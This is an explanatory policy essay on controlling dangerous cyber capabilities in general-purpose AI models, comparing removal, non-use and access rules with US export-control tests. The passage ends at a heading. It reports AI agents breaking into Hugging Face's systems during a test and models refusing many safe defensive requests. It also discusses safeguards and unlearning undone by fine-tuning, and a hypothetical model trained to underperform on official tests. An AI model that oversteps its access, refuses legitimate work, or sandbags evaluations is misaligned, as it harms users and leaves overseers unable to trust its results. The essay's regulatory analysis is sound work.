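# Regulating dangerous capabilities inside general-purpose AI models: removal, non-use or restricted access

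## The problem: a dangerous ability inside a product bought for other uses

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, such as translating a contract, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. Some models also have dangerous capabilities, which could materially help someone cause serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or with a biological weapon. To prevent the harm but keep the ordinary uses, a government can order developers to remove the capability, order people not to use it, or limit who may obtain the model. Export-control law had to address a similar problem long before AI, because cameras, navigation receivers and computer chips made for civilians often contain functions that an army would also want.

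Suppose a payroll software company pays for access to a general-purpose model so that its engineers can write and repair code faster. One engineer asks the model to check the code that reads bank files. The model finds that the code never checks the length of one field, writes a fix, and adds a test file that crashes the old version but not the new one. This is good maintenance work, but the test file is also what security people call a proof of concept, a minimal input showing that a flaw is real. Anyone with that file who finds a customer still running the old version has the start of an attack.

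How much a proof of concept helps an attacker depends on the flaw. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) built 430 tasks around known vulnerabilities and split each into analysis, proof of concept and exploit, which is code that turns the flaw into something like a break-in. Three security experts graded each proof of concept by how little work remained before an attacker could use it. On the 27 tasks with the top grade, meaning the least work remained, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a working exploit 15 times unaided and 26 times when given the proof of concept. Any two experts agreed on whether an item was safe or risky 82.4% of the time, so a rule against "helping with attacks" would rely on a distinction that specialists disagree about in roughly one comparison in six.

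A developer can give a model the skill to attack computer systems without setting out to do so. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual strength in computer security. Its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they had not explicitly trained it for this. The skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. An earlier Anthropic model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts; Mythos Preview did it 181 times. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found an improvement over earlier models in its own tests. When the payroll company upgrades to a better coding assistant, it can therefore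 also get a model that is better at writing exploits, even if nobody at the company wants that ability.

### Weights, training and remote use

Programmers write the instructions that conventional software follows, but a general-purpose model acquires its abilities through training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this training in stages. In pre-training, developers run enormous numbers of examples through a network of connected nodes and adjust the strength of the connections whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding good answers. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the strengths of the connections, called the model weights. Developers therefore cannot remove the ability to look for unchecked field lengths by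 deleting a line of code.

Most business customers never possess the weights. They use the model remotely: the weights sit on machines that the developer or a cloud provider runs, the customer sends a request over the internet, and an answer comes back. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then download a copy, run it privately and change it. Publication is hard to undo. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the point that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. (A safeguard, here and below, is any measure that stops a model from exercising a capability it still has.)

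### Why the buyer cannot take the ability out

A customer who uses a model remotely cannot remove an ability from it, because the customer has no access to the weights. The payroll company can tell its engineers not to ask for exploits, and it can filter the answers they see, but neither measure changes the weights, so the model can still write exploits.

If the company downloads an open-weight model instead, it can retrain its own copy until the model fails every hacking question the company can think of, but the model may still have the ability and only have stopped showing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for making models forget, and counts removal as successful only if the treated model is equivalent to one that never saw the material. None of the families of methods it reviews meets that standard, and it concludes that the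 usual tests cannot certify removal against someone who is trying to recover what was lost. Recovery can be quick. In one experiment in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a standard technique lowered a small model's score on hazardous biology questions from 64.8% to 38.9%, and 25 steps of fine-tuning raised it back to 61.0%.

There is a deeper difficulty, which would trouble the developer as well. Dangerous and useful skills overlap inside the network. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons:

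- Defensive and offensive work share vocabulary and syntax.
- The early and middle layers of the network represent the two in similar ways, and they diverge mostly in the later layers.
- Networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the same weights serve several purposes at once.

Checking a patch and exploiting the flaw it is meant to fix differ mainly in the final step. *Position* (2026), a paper on what "unlearning" should mean, argues that if training data contributed to a useful skill, a model indistinguishable from one never trained on that data must lose the skill too. A coding model that could no longer recognise an unchecked field length would be safer, but the payroll company would have little reason to buy it.

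The overlap probably varies a lot between capabilities. A laboratory protocol for a particular virus has little to do with payroll code, so a developer might leave it out of training with little effect on customers like this one. Finding software flaws is close to the worst case, because it is nearly the same ability the customer is paying for.

### Three kinds of rule, and who can obey them

A removal rule requires that the model not have the capability. A non-use rule allows the model to keep the capability but forbids or blocks its use. An access rule limits who may obtain the weights or use the model. People along the supply chain differ in which of these requirements they can meet.

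| | Removal rule | Non-use rule | Access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can try, during training or after it, without proof of success | Can train refusals and screen remote traffic; loses sight of use after publishing the weights | Chooses whether to publish the weights and which customers to accept |
| Company deploying the model in its own product | Cannot through remote use; can retrain a copy it holds, again without proof | Can filter and log what passes through its product | Can screen its own customers |
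| Distributor (cloud provider or download site) | Cannot, in that role | A cloud provider can close an account; a download site sees nothing after the download | Can decline to host, or check who is asking |
| End user | Cannot | Can refrain from dangerous requests | Can refuse to share an account or a copy |

Anthropic's product line shows how two of these forms can share one set of weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable has classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, and any request they flag as concerning cybersecurity goes to a weaker model. For Mythos, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards and limited which customers could use it. The arrangement was still in place in November, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable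 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for the unrestricted version. A company might sell a product like Fable under a non-use rule and one like Mythos under an access rule.

Blocking a model from using a capability would not satisfy a rule that requires removing it. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests removal, but the first sentence accurately reports that the model "will be blocked from" cybersecurity tasks. If a payroll company signed a declaration that its coding assistant lacked offensive capability when classifiers only blocked its use, the declaration would be false on the day it was signed, however well the classifiers worked. ITPro reported that Anthropic had also tried something closer to removal, experimenting with efforts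 to "differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which no customer could have done.

Blocking dangerous uses also blocks some legitimate ones, including some defensive work. Of the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested, five refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Leading models refused to help Hugging Face with its defence, so it switched to open-weight models run under its own control.

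This suggests that a legal duty should fall on someone who can perform it. A removal rule aimed at the payroll company would fail this test, because the company could comply only by giving up the model. The rule would then amount to a ban on buying the model.

The principle rules out requiring the engineers to remove the ability, which they cannot do, but it still leaves them with other duties. They did not design the safeguards and have no say in who else becomes a customer, but they can refrain from asking for attacks, protect their login details, and run the model where it cannot reach other people's systems. The principle's real weakness is that it rules out impossible duties without showing that a possible duty will do any good. A criminal with an account can obey a non-use rule but has no intention of doing so. A regulator therefore also has to ask who is willing to comply and whose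 failure to comply anyone would notice.

Scholars disagree about how far regulation should target AI models rather than their uses. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the model is a poor target and that regulation should address uses and impacts instead. Their reasons are that one model serves hiring, lending and children's stories, whose risks have little in common, and that model-level rules end up relying on crude proxies such as the amount of computing power used in training. Much existing law already favors this approach. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no leading developer. They found prohibitions on what people do with a system nearly four times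 as often as prohibitions on what a system can do. They argue that enforcement therefore comes only after harm has happened. They also observe that training fixes a model's capabilities and that every product built on the model inherits them.

The argument for regulating uses seems right for hiring and lending, where the harm depends on the setting. It is weaker for exploit writing because the ability is in the model's weights, so every product built on the model has it, even payroll software. The person who misuses it may also have no connection to anyone who could have written sensible rules for payroll.

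### The minimum of export law

The United States has two main sets of export controls. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and related technical data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The EAR rely largely on a control list, in which each entry, or ECCN, is a numbered description of a kind of item. ECCN 3A090, for example, covers certain advanced computing chips. Listing an item does not ban its sale, but the seller may need a license, meaning government permission for the transaction, depending on the entry, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

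An end-use control instead requires a license because of what an item will do or whom it will serve, regardless of what the item is or where it is going. A November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses both approaches. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for companies with American headquarters. It also requires licenses for chips going to overseas data centers that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other listed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, classes this second requirement as an end-use control. Chip exporters and data centers have to investigate their customers. The drafters evidently considered who could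 find out who is renting a chip, since the chip itself doesn't provide that information.

The EAR also treat it as an export when an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* applies export control law to what models write. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, and every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR-controlled technical data in at least one weapons category. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control" the sending. The article argues that when a model is used remotely, the most defensible candidate is the developer that also runs it, even if a user tricked the model into answering.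 It sets open-weight models aside as a separate problem.

That allocation only partly fits the principle about ability. The developer is the best-placed party because it controls the service, but it often cannot tell who is using it. The same technical data may need no license for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia, and users can lie about their nationality and location. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how this became a practical problem in June 2026. The Commerce Department required licenses before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, and the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones.

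The comparison with export law is limited because export controls govern transfers across borders or to foreign persons. If an American citizen in Ohio uses a coding model to attack a hospital in Ohio, nobody has exported anything, but an AI rule might aim to prevent just this sort of harm. The comparison fits accidents even less well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own evaluation, with reduced safeguards and no customer involved. Woodward and Rogoyski blamed containment and deployment, and requiring a license to sell the model abroad would not have changed either.

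Under export law, officials have to decide whether a civilian product with a sensitive function inside it counts as a controlled product before they ask where it is going. Borders matter less to this decision, because the same question arises for an AI model that never leaves the country. Export lawyers have worked out several competing tests for answering that question.

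## The "specially designed" test: when a general product counts as a controlled one

Many entries on the American control lists cover goods "specially designed" for some purpose, such as equipment for detonating explosives or components for military aircraft. The phrase determines whether an ordinary pump or program is legally treated like the weapon it could be used with. An export lawyer deciding whether the payroll company's coding assistant counts as a hacking tool would start with this test.

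### Decades without an agreed meaning

Until 2013 the EAR used "specially designed" throughout the control list but defined it only for missile technology. Companies interpreted it in incompatible ways, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013). Some applied the missile definition, which was based on exclusive use, to everything they sold. Two commenters argued for the exclusive-use reading by citing minutes from a 1975 meeting of COCOM, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls. Other companies assumed that a part was not controlled if it performed like any civilian part, while many assumed that even a trivial change of shape for a controlled product made the part controlled. Competitors selling much the same part could therefore follow different rules.

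The designer's intent doesn't settle whether a product was "specially designed", because the designer may have retired, the records may be gone, and a jury can't inspect a motive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed rule *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012) set nine objectives for a new definition, including that nobody should have to "divine the intentions of the original designer". By 2013 BIS wanted wording under which ten people with the same facts would reach the same answer. It also published a *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* that takes exporters through the definition as a series of yes-or-no questions.

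BIS's first draft of the definition, in 2011, tried to avoid design intent. Commenters pointed out that a general-purpose part could then become controlled merely because its first buyer put it in a controlled product. BIS therefore restored a limited role for intent. Under the definition in force since October 2013, nobody has to prove a bad purpose for an item to be controlled, but evidence of what its developers expected can sometimes release it from control.

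### What comes under the definition

BIS calls the structure "catch and release". Paragraph (a), the catch, has two branches. Under (a)(1), an item is specially designed if its "development" gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for meeting or surpassing the performance levels, characteristics or functions in the control list entry. "Development" means every stage before serial production, including design research and prototype testing.

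BIS's current definitions use a garage door opener as an example. One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so somebody could wire it to a charge. It isn't specially designed for detonation, because its range is short and its coding is less advanced than detonation equipment usually needs. A device with longer range, interference-proof coding and signals specific to blasting caps would qualify, because those properties have a "central or special" causal link to the controlled function. The test doesn't require exclusive use, so other products may have the same properties. It also doesn't depend on a product's main purpose, unlike one exclusion in the encryption entries.

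In 2013, BIS conceded that the "peculiarly responsible" standard, if used alone for parts and components, would leave "too much room for subjectivity". It later proposed a definition of the term in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, but the final rule's list of new definitions doesn't include it (Federal Register, 2016).

For parts and similar items, the definition adds a much broader test in paragraph (a)(2). It covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" a listed commodity, however insignificant. Without the releases in paragraph (b), it would cover far too much.

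### The six releases

Two pieces of jargon come first. An EAR99 item is one that the EAR cover but the control list doesn't name, like most consumer goods. Some listed items need a license only for anti-terrorism reasons, which is the lightest level of control. "Lightly controlled" below means either. Paragraph (b) releases a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software if any one of these is true:

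1. The government has already classified it somewhere that doesn't depend on the phrase. Companies can request such a ruling, and the Commerce, State and Defense Departments must all agree to it.
2. It is a screw, washer, spring, wire or one of a few other named bits of hardware.
3. It is equivalent to something used in or with a lightly controlled product that is or was in production.
4. Its developers knew it would go into listed products and also into lightly controlled ones.
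5. They developed it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. They developed it for unlisted products alone, or for a mix of unlisted products and those under anti-terrorism controls.

The third release applies regardless of what a part was originally designed for. In a 2012 example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a radiator was designed in the 1980s for large military transport vehicles. When it became cheap, a manufacturer put it in a civilian fire truck, and after the truck entered production the radiator was no longer specially designed. But "equivalent" has a strict meaning. Under BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), a civilian aircraft's fuel pump is still equivalent after an engineer reshapes it to fit a military aircraft, but not if the engineer also uses stronger materials so that it pumps at higher pressure.

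To use any of the last three releases, a company must have and keep documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts, that establish its claim "in their totality". Without them, the release isn't available, even if the claim is true. A reseller must get the evidence from the original developer or another reliable source, or use one of the first three releases instead. Later sales don't change a product's classification, even if a pump built for both markets ends up selling only to air forces.

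The ITAR version, in eCFR's *Specially designed*, works almost identically for military items. It has five releases instead of six, because the sixth covers an anti-terrorism category that the ITAR don't have. Its comparisons are with products that are not on the US Munitions List. It also states that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer when a person deliberately avoids the facts. Exporters check the ITAR first and then the EAR, sometimes applying the "specially designed" test three times to one part. A part released under the ITAR can still be specially designed under the EAR.

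None of the releases apply to finished products, so (a)(1) is the entire test for a ship, a computer or a milling machine. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a model counts as software or as part of a finished machine.

### The entry for hacking tools

The control list entry closest to the coding assistant is ECCN 4D004, which covers programs "specially designed" or modified to generate what the entry calls "intrusion software", to deliver it, or to exercise "command and control" over it. According to a law firm's summary, *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*, intrusion software is specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also either extracts or changes data or diverts a program into running instructions supplied from outside.

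By that definition, a finished exploit that gets past the protections and runs an attacker's instructions is probably intrusion software, but the engineer's test file probably isn't, because it only crashes the old payroll code. Even so, the entry doesn't control the exploit itself. Access Now, a digital rights group, explained that the controls apply to the products that help people use intrusion software, such as the administration software behind it and the systems that infect targets.

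The wording began in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree by consensus on common control lists and then write them into national law. In 2013 the members added controls on tools for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, according to the 2015 Federal Register notice in which BIS proposed to adopt the text. They also added controls on the technology for developing intrusion software. Non-government organisations had raised concerns that repressive governments were using such tools to eavesdrop on dissidents and reporters, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States update*.

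Security researchers and companies objected strongly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) reports almost 300 comments on the 2015 proposal. Commenters complained that the entries were too broad and described the wrong things, that they would require licenses for legitimate work, and that the technology control "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". The concern about research is understandable, because a researcher who tells a foreign software maker exactly how to get past its protections shares knowledge that would also help someone build an attack.

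BIS dropped the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. The members agreed on three changes in December 2017. "Command and control" replaced the vaguer language about operation and communication. The technology entry no longer covered vulnerability disclosure or responses to cyber incidents. 4D004 no longer covered software limited to delivering updates with the system owner's authorisation, unless the updated product is itself a controlled tool or intrusion software. The revised text kept the word "generation", which is the relevant term for a model that writes exploits on request.

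The American version took effect in January 2022 with a new license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters ship without applying for a license. ACE covers most destinations, but not the countries under the tightest embargoes. It also excludes many government customers and some private ones in other countries of concern, with carve-outs for banks, insurers, hospitals and US subsidiaries. ACE adds a non-use condition to an entry based on what a product was designed for. An exporter can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that the tool will be used to interfere with someone's systems without the owner's permission.

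The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the new entries to produce about 50 license applications a year, and it estimated the yearly paperwork for the whole rule at 84 hours, or $2,520. It clearly expected a small trade in specialist tools. Even some of these tools fall outside the new entries, because under the 2021 rule software that meets certain encryption entries stays in them. BIS's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) discusses a company whose penetration-testing software already had an encryption classification.

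### Are weights software, technology or part of a machine?

Before applying 4D004 to a model, someone has to decide whether its weights count as software. The EAR defines software as a collection of "programs", and a program as "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into one. Weights are numbers that a separate, fairly short program reads and uses in its arithmetic. The weights and that program together look like software, but the weights alone are more like a very large table that the program reads from.

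The EAR defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use or operation of an item, and lists "models, formulae, tables" among the forms it can take. The drafters presumably had engineering models in mind, but model weights, as a table of numbers an AI system needs to operate, fit the definition fairly well. When BIS wrote an entry for model weights in 2025, it put them in the technology group.

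The third possibility is that a company sells a server with the model already installed. The EAR define a system as a combination of equipment, software and other items that operate together to perform a function. ECCN 4A005, the hardware counterpart to 4D004, covers systems and equipment specially designed or modified for the same hacking purposes.

| The weights count as | Entry | Main test | Ways out for a general-purpose model |
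|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 4D004 | "Peculiarly responsible", or modified for the purpose | The paragraph (b) releases; license exception ACE |
| Technology | 4E001 | Mostly whether the information is "required" for a controlled item | Showing that it isn't required; the vulnerability disclosure and incident response exclusions; ACE |
| Part of a finished system | 4A005 | "Peculiarly responsible", or modified for the purpose | No release; only ACE |

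The "required" test uses the same "peculiarly responsible" standard as (a)(1) but applies it to a portion of the information. In BIS's example, a product needs a license if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Manufacturing methods A, B and C together reach only 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets the product to 400. Only D and E are "required" and therefore controlled, so the factory can share A, B and C freely.

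Probably no one could point to the weights in a coding model that correspond to D and E. As Ronchetti's work on unlearning suggested, the same weights serve several purposes, so no portion can be cut out and licensed separately. Either the whole file is "required" for writing exploits, including what it encodes about payroll, or none of it is. The test works better on training methods. Suppose a developer's ordinary training method produces a model that rarely completes an exploit, and further training on break-in exercises makes it do so reliably. The exercises are then a fair match for D and E.

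In entry 4E001, the paragraph on technology for the controlled hacking tools refers to the EAR's General Technology Note, which brings in the "required" test. The paragraph on technology for developing intrusion software doesn't mention the note, so it is less clear that the test applies there. A developer could still argue that its weights aren't "necessary" for writing an exploit, since people wrote exploits long before language models existed. That argument gets weaker as models find flaws that people have missed.

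### The coding model under entry 4D004

Suppose a model's weights and the program that runs them count as software, and a developer wants to send a copy to a customer abroad. Because 4D004 describes a function, the test under (a)(1) is whether the model has properties peculiarly responsible for generating intrusion software.

The garage door opener is a good precedent for the older Anthropic model that almost never produced a working Firefox exploit. That model had a weak form of the ability, much as the opener has a weak form of a detonator's signal. The opener fell outside the definition because its properties fell short, so the precedent works against the model's successor, Claude Mythos Preview, whose properties don't. Anthropic could argue that the properties responsible are general skill in code and reasoning, which are no more "central" to exploits than to bug fixing. But (a)(1) allows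 for properties that several products share. A model this strong seems more likely than not to meet the definition, though BIS's ten people might well disagree with one another.

The releases then take the model back out of the "specially designed" definition. A model fits the fourth release almost exactly if its developer expected customers to build both security tools and payroll software with it, and has development records that show this. Most such developers would have the records, because their business plans mainly describe the range of possible customers.

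The fifth release fits general-purpose AI models badly, even though it is meant for general-purpose software. Software qualifies if its developers had no particular type of commodity in mind, and BIS's examples of types are aircraft and machine tools. If computers are also a type, almost no software qualifies. If they aren't, even a purpose-built exploit generator might qualify, provided it works on any computer. BIS wrote these releases around the product that a part goes into rather than the harm the part can do by itself.

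Under the third release, the "form" of software means its design, logic flow and algorithms, and its "performance capability" means how effectively it does its job. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, so if Fable's weights are running inside an unlisted payroll product, Anthropic could argue that Mythos's weights are equivalent to them and therefore released. The argument is good if the item is the weights but poor if it is the whole service, because Fable's classifiers keep it from doing what Mythos does. The definition doesn't specify which comparison to make, because the question doesn't arise for a part like a fuel pump, which has no classifiers.

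A specialist model is treated differently. If a start-up trains a general model further on break-ins to sell to police forces, its contracts would rule out the fourth and fifth releases. The entry also covers software "modified" for the purpose, whereas the releases only take an item out of "specially designed". The start-up knows what it trained the model for, so it can reasonably be responsible for classifying it. The payroll company can't, because if it ships the general model inside its own product, it depends on the developer's records or on finding an equivalent already on sale.

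The "specially designed" test matters only if the EAR apply, and they don't apply to software or technology that meets their definition of "published". A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download may therefore avoid the test, even though nobody can recall weights once they are openly released.

### Abilities that nobody designed

The natural objection to using this test for AI is that it depends on design purpose, and the worrying abilities are often not designed. A test based on engineers' intentions would miss Mythos Preview's skill at exploits, for example, which nobody had aimed for.

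The usual answer, which seems right for the "catch" part of the test, is that "peculiarly responsible" concerns an item's properties, not its developer's motives. The wording supports this. A model's skill results from its training whether or not anyone wanted it, and training is development by any reasonable reading. There is some evidence the other way. In 2012, BIS explained that mere capability isn't enough unless "someone did something during the item's development" so that it would reach the controlled function, and "so that" suggests purpose. But the definition doesn't include that phrase, and the garage door example concerns only range and coding.

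It fails on the releases, three of which depend on what the developers expected. The broad meaning of "knowledge" doesn't close the gap, because the releases depend on knowledge of where the software will be used, not of what it can do. After Mythos Preview, any company that trains a much better coding model must be aware of a high probability that it will also be better at exploits. But even a developer that fully expects its model to write exploits qualifies for the fourth release if it also expects the model to write payroll code, and almost every general-purpose model meets that condition.

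BIS anticipated this problem in general terms in 2013, when it wrote that if an item is important enough to control regardless of its designer's intent, the government has an obligation to list it by description. Some entries already do this without using "specially designed". One covers valves of at least 5 mm with a bellows seal and a particular range of alloys, and an inspector can check all three features without knowing why the valve was made. For emergent abilities, a similar entry based on performance would work better than the "specially designed" test, if someone can find a measurable threshold equivalent to the 5 mm minimum.

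### What an AI version could ask

An AI version of the test could keep the catch and replace most of the releases. It would first measure what the model can do when testers switch off its safeguards and try hard to draw the ability out. A threshold might be the share of a fixed set of flaws that the model turns into working exploits. The test would then measure how much the model adds to what people can already get. This keeps the good idea in the third release but compares models only on the dangerous task. A model that matches an uncontrolled one at writing payroll code but far exceeds it at writing exploits would be like the pump with the stronger materials.

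Development records would still be useful. If they showed that a company had trained a model on break-ins, the model could be controlled at a lower level of performance, but evidence of innocent intentions would no longer exempt a strong model. The developer would have to test the model and pass the result down the supply chain, because neither the payroll company nor a cloud provider has the training records, and most customers don't have the weights.

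A developer could game each part of this. It writes its own records, so it could describe exploit exercises as "code robustness training" in every planning document. The rule that documents must establish a claim in their totality helps a little, since contracts and sales pitches are harder to keep consistent with that description. The developer could also train the model to do badly on the official test while leaving the ability recoverable, so testers would need to try some fine-tuning before accepting a low score. Or it could stop just under the threshold, at the equivalent of 399 MHz, and sell the missing piece separately, for instance as an agent program that lets the model run its exploits, check what failed and try again.

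Companies could also abuse the comparison. A company could put a strong model inside an ordinary product, wait for sales to begin, and then cite that product as proof that equivalents are already on the market. A rule could exclude a developer's own products from the comparison, but rivals releasing similar models in the same month would still give each other equivalents to cite.

Some of this would be harder if officials classified strong models before launch. The first release already provides a procedure, in which three departments must agree that the software isn't specially designed. Developers of general-purpose models have little reason to use that procedure today, because they can classify their models themselves under the fourth release and keep the paperwork on file.

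## De minimis thresholds: how much controlled content makes the whole product controlled

Suppose a payroll company in Germany builds an American model into its software and sells it in Brazil. If the model alone would need a license to go to Brazil, the payroll software may need one too. For most foreign-made products, the EAR use a percentage called the de minimis threshold, and a product with no more controlled American content than that falls outside US control. The ITAR have no such percentage, so a military part stays controlled whatever it goes into.

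The threshold applies only to foreign-made products. An American-made item is subject to the EAR wherever it is, so an American developer couldn't use the threshold for the model itself.

### The calculation

The formula is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*:

percentage = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made product) × 100

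For most countries, a product with 25% or less controlled content isn't subject to the EAR. The limit is 10% for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, short lists of heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran.

The top number also depends on the destination. An American part counts as controlled content only if sending that part to the product's destination would require a license. Suppose a German factory sells a testing machine for $200,000. It contains a $16,000 American sensor that would need a license for either Brazil or Iran, and a $12,000 American controller that would need one only for Iran.

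- **Brazil:** only the sensor counts. $16,000 ÷ $200,000 is 8%, which is under the 25% limit.
- **Iran:** both parts count. $28,000 ÷ $200,000 is 14%, which is over the 10% limit.

The factory can ship the machine to Brazil without considering the EAR further. If it ships the same machine to Iran, the EAR apply to the whole machine, including the German parts.

The company calculates the percentage of controlled content itself and keeps a record of its method. It uses fair market prices, so a subsidiary can't shrink the percentage by buying parts cheaply from its American parent. Parts that need a license only because of the end use or end user don't count as controlled content. A factory can usually do this calculation because it has an invoice for each part and can look up or ask for the part's classification.

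### What counts as inside the product

American content is "incorporated" if it is essential to the product's functioning, normally included in its sale, and reexported with it. Software can also be "bundled" if it is shipped with a product and configured for it but not physically built in.

A company can count software as part of the foreign hardware it is bundled with only if the software is lightly controlled. Otherwise, the company must assess separately whether the software is subject to the EAR. The hacking-tools entry, 4D004, carries national security controls, so a company couldn't avoid them by installing a model covered by 4D004 on an expensive foreign server and counting the model as a small part of the price.

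When American software goes into foreign software, the ordinary percentages apply, but the value of the foreign software can include an estimate of all its future sales. Suppose the German payroll company pays a single fee of $300,000 for a controlled American program and has $1 million in orders for its own product. The controlled share is 30%, which is too high for any destination. If the company expects another $5 million in sales, the share falls to 5%, which is low enough for every destination. The estimate must be consistent with the company's documents, but an optimistic forecast would still produce a lower percentage than a cautious one for the same program.

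A company that mixes American technology into foreign technology must send BIS a one-time report and wait thirty days before relying on its de minimis calculation. This requirement could apply to AI models because their weights might count as technology. The de minimis rule compares goods with goods, software with software and technology with technology, so it doesn't clearly cover payroll software that contains weights classified as technology.

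### Items with no minimum

Some foreign-made products are subject to the EAR if they contain any amount of certain controlled American content. This applies to foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled American encryption technology, and to foreign products containing certain American military parts when they go to countries under an American arms embargo. Certain foreign-made chip-manufacturing equipment going to China can also become subject to the EAR because it contains a single listed American chip, unless an exclusion applies.

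These exceptions make sense because the percentage measures how much of a product's value comes from American content. That is a tolerable basis for deciding whether US rules should apply to a testing machine, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a cheap part can contribute the most to the danger.

### A $2,000 chip in a $60 million jet

The best-known example of the ITAR approach, often called the see-through rule, is the QRS-11, a gyroscope on a chip. It weighed two ounces, measured about an inch across and had no moving parts. FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners* reported that Thales used it in a standby instrument for several Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer aircraft. On Boeing's jets, a box containing three of the chips showed the pilot the aircraft's yaw, roll and pitch, according to a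 report that Arms Control Wonk (2005) quoted.

The guidance system of the Maverick missile also used the chip. In 1993, the State Department determined that the chip had "significant military utility", so exporting it required a license. The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006) put the chip's price below $2,000 and the jet's at $60 million. Even three chips at $2,000 each are only 0.01% of the jet's price, or one thousandth of the strictest de minimis limit. The de minimis rule wouldn't have applied to Boeing's jets, because they were American, but at that share the two systems would treat a foreign jet with the same box very differently.

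Under the ITAR, the percentage made no difference, so Boeing needed the State Department's permission to export each jet. Under the current wording in eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, listed military items "remain subject to this subchapter following incorporation or integration" into unlisted products, unless the rules provide otherwise.

According to the charges, Boeing exported 94 jets without that permission between 2000 and 2003, including 19 to China, even though the law specifically prohibited sending such items there. SpaceDaily, though, reports that Boeing eventually acknowledged 96 aircraft and 27 spare boxes. The State Department had told Boeing to stop, but the company's lawyers advised that the department had no jurisdiction. According to the charges, managers had also declared on shipping certificates that no license was necessary. In the fall of 2003, two more 737s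 could go to China only after President Bush signed a last-minute waiver.

In March 2006, Boeing agreed to pay $15 million, or about $160,000 per jet. It also agreed to appoint an outside compliance official for two years and to pay for external audits. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) called the payment one of the largest for ITAR violations. Boeing accepted the State Department's authority to decide which technologies are military items, but it "neither admits nor denies" the allegations, according to the settlement as quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kid Gloves* (2006).

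Boeing's executives argued that an enemy who wanted the chip had better options than buying a $60 million jet and taking it apart. This argument is strong for the jets but weaker for the 27 spare boxes, which someone could take apart without buying an aircraft. Some officials and politicians still saw a danger. The Washington Times (2004) reported that two members of Congress had written to Secretary of State Colin Powell objecting to the chips going to China in jets for China Southern Airlines.

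### The exception for cockpit instruments

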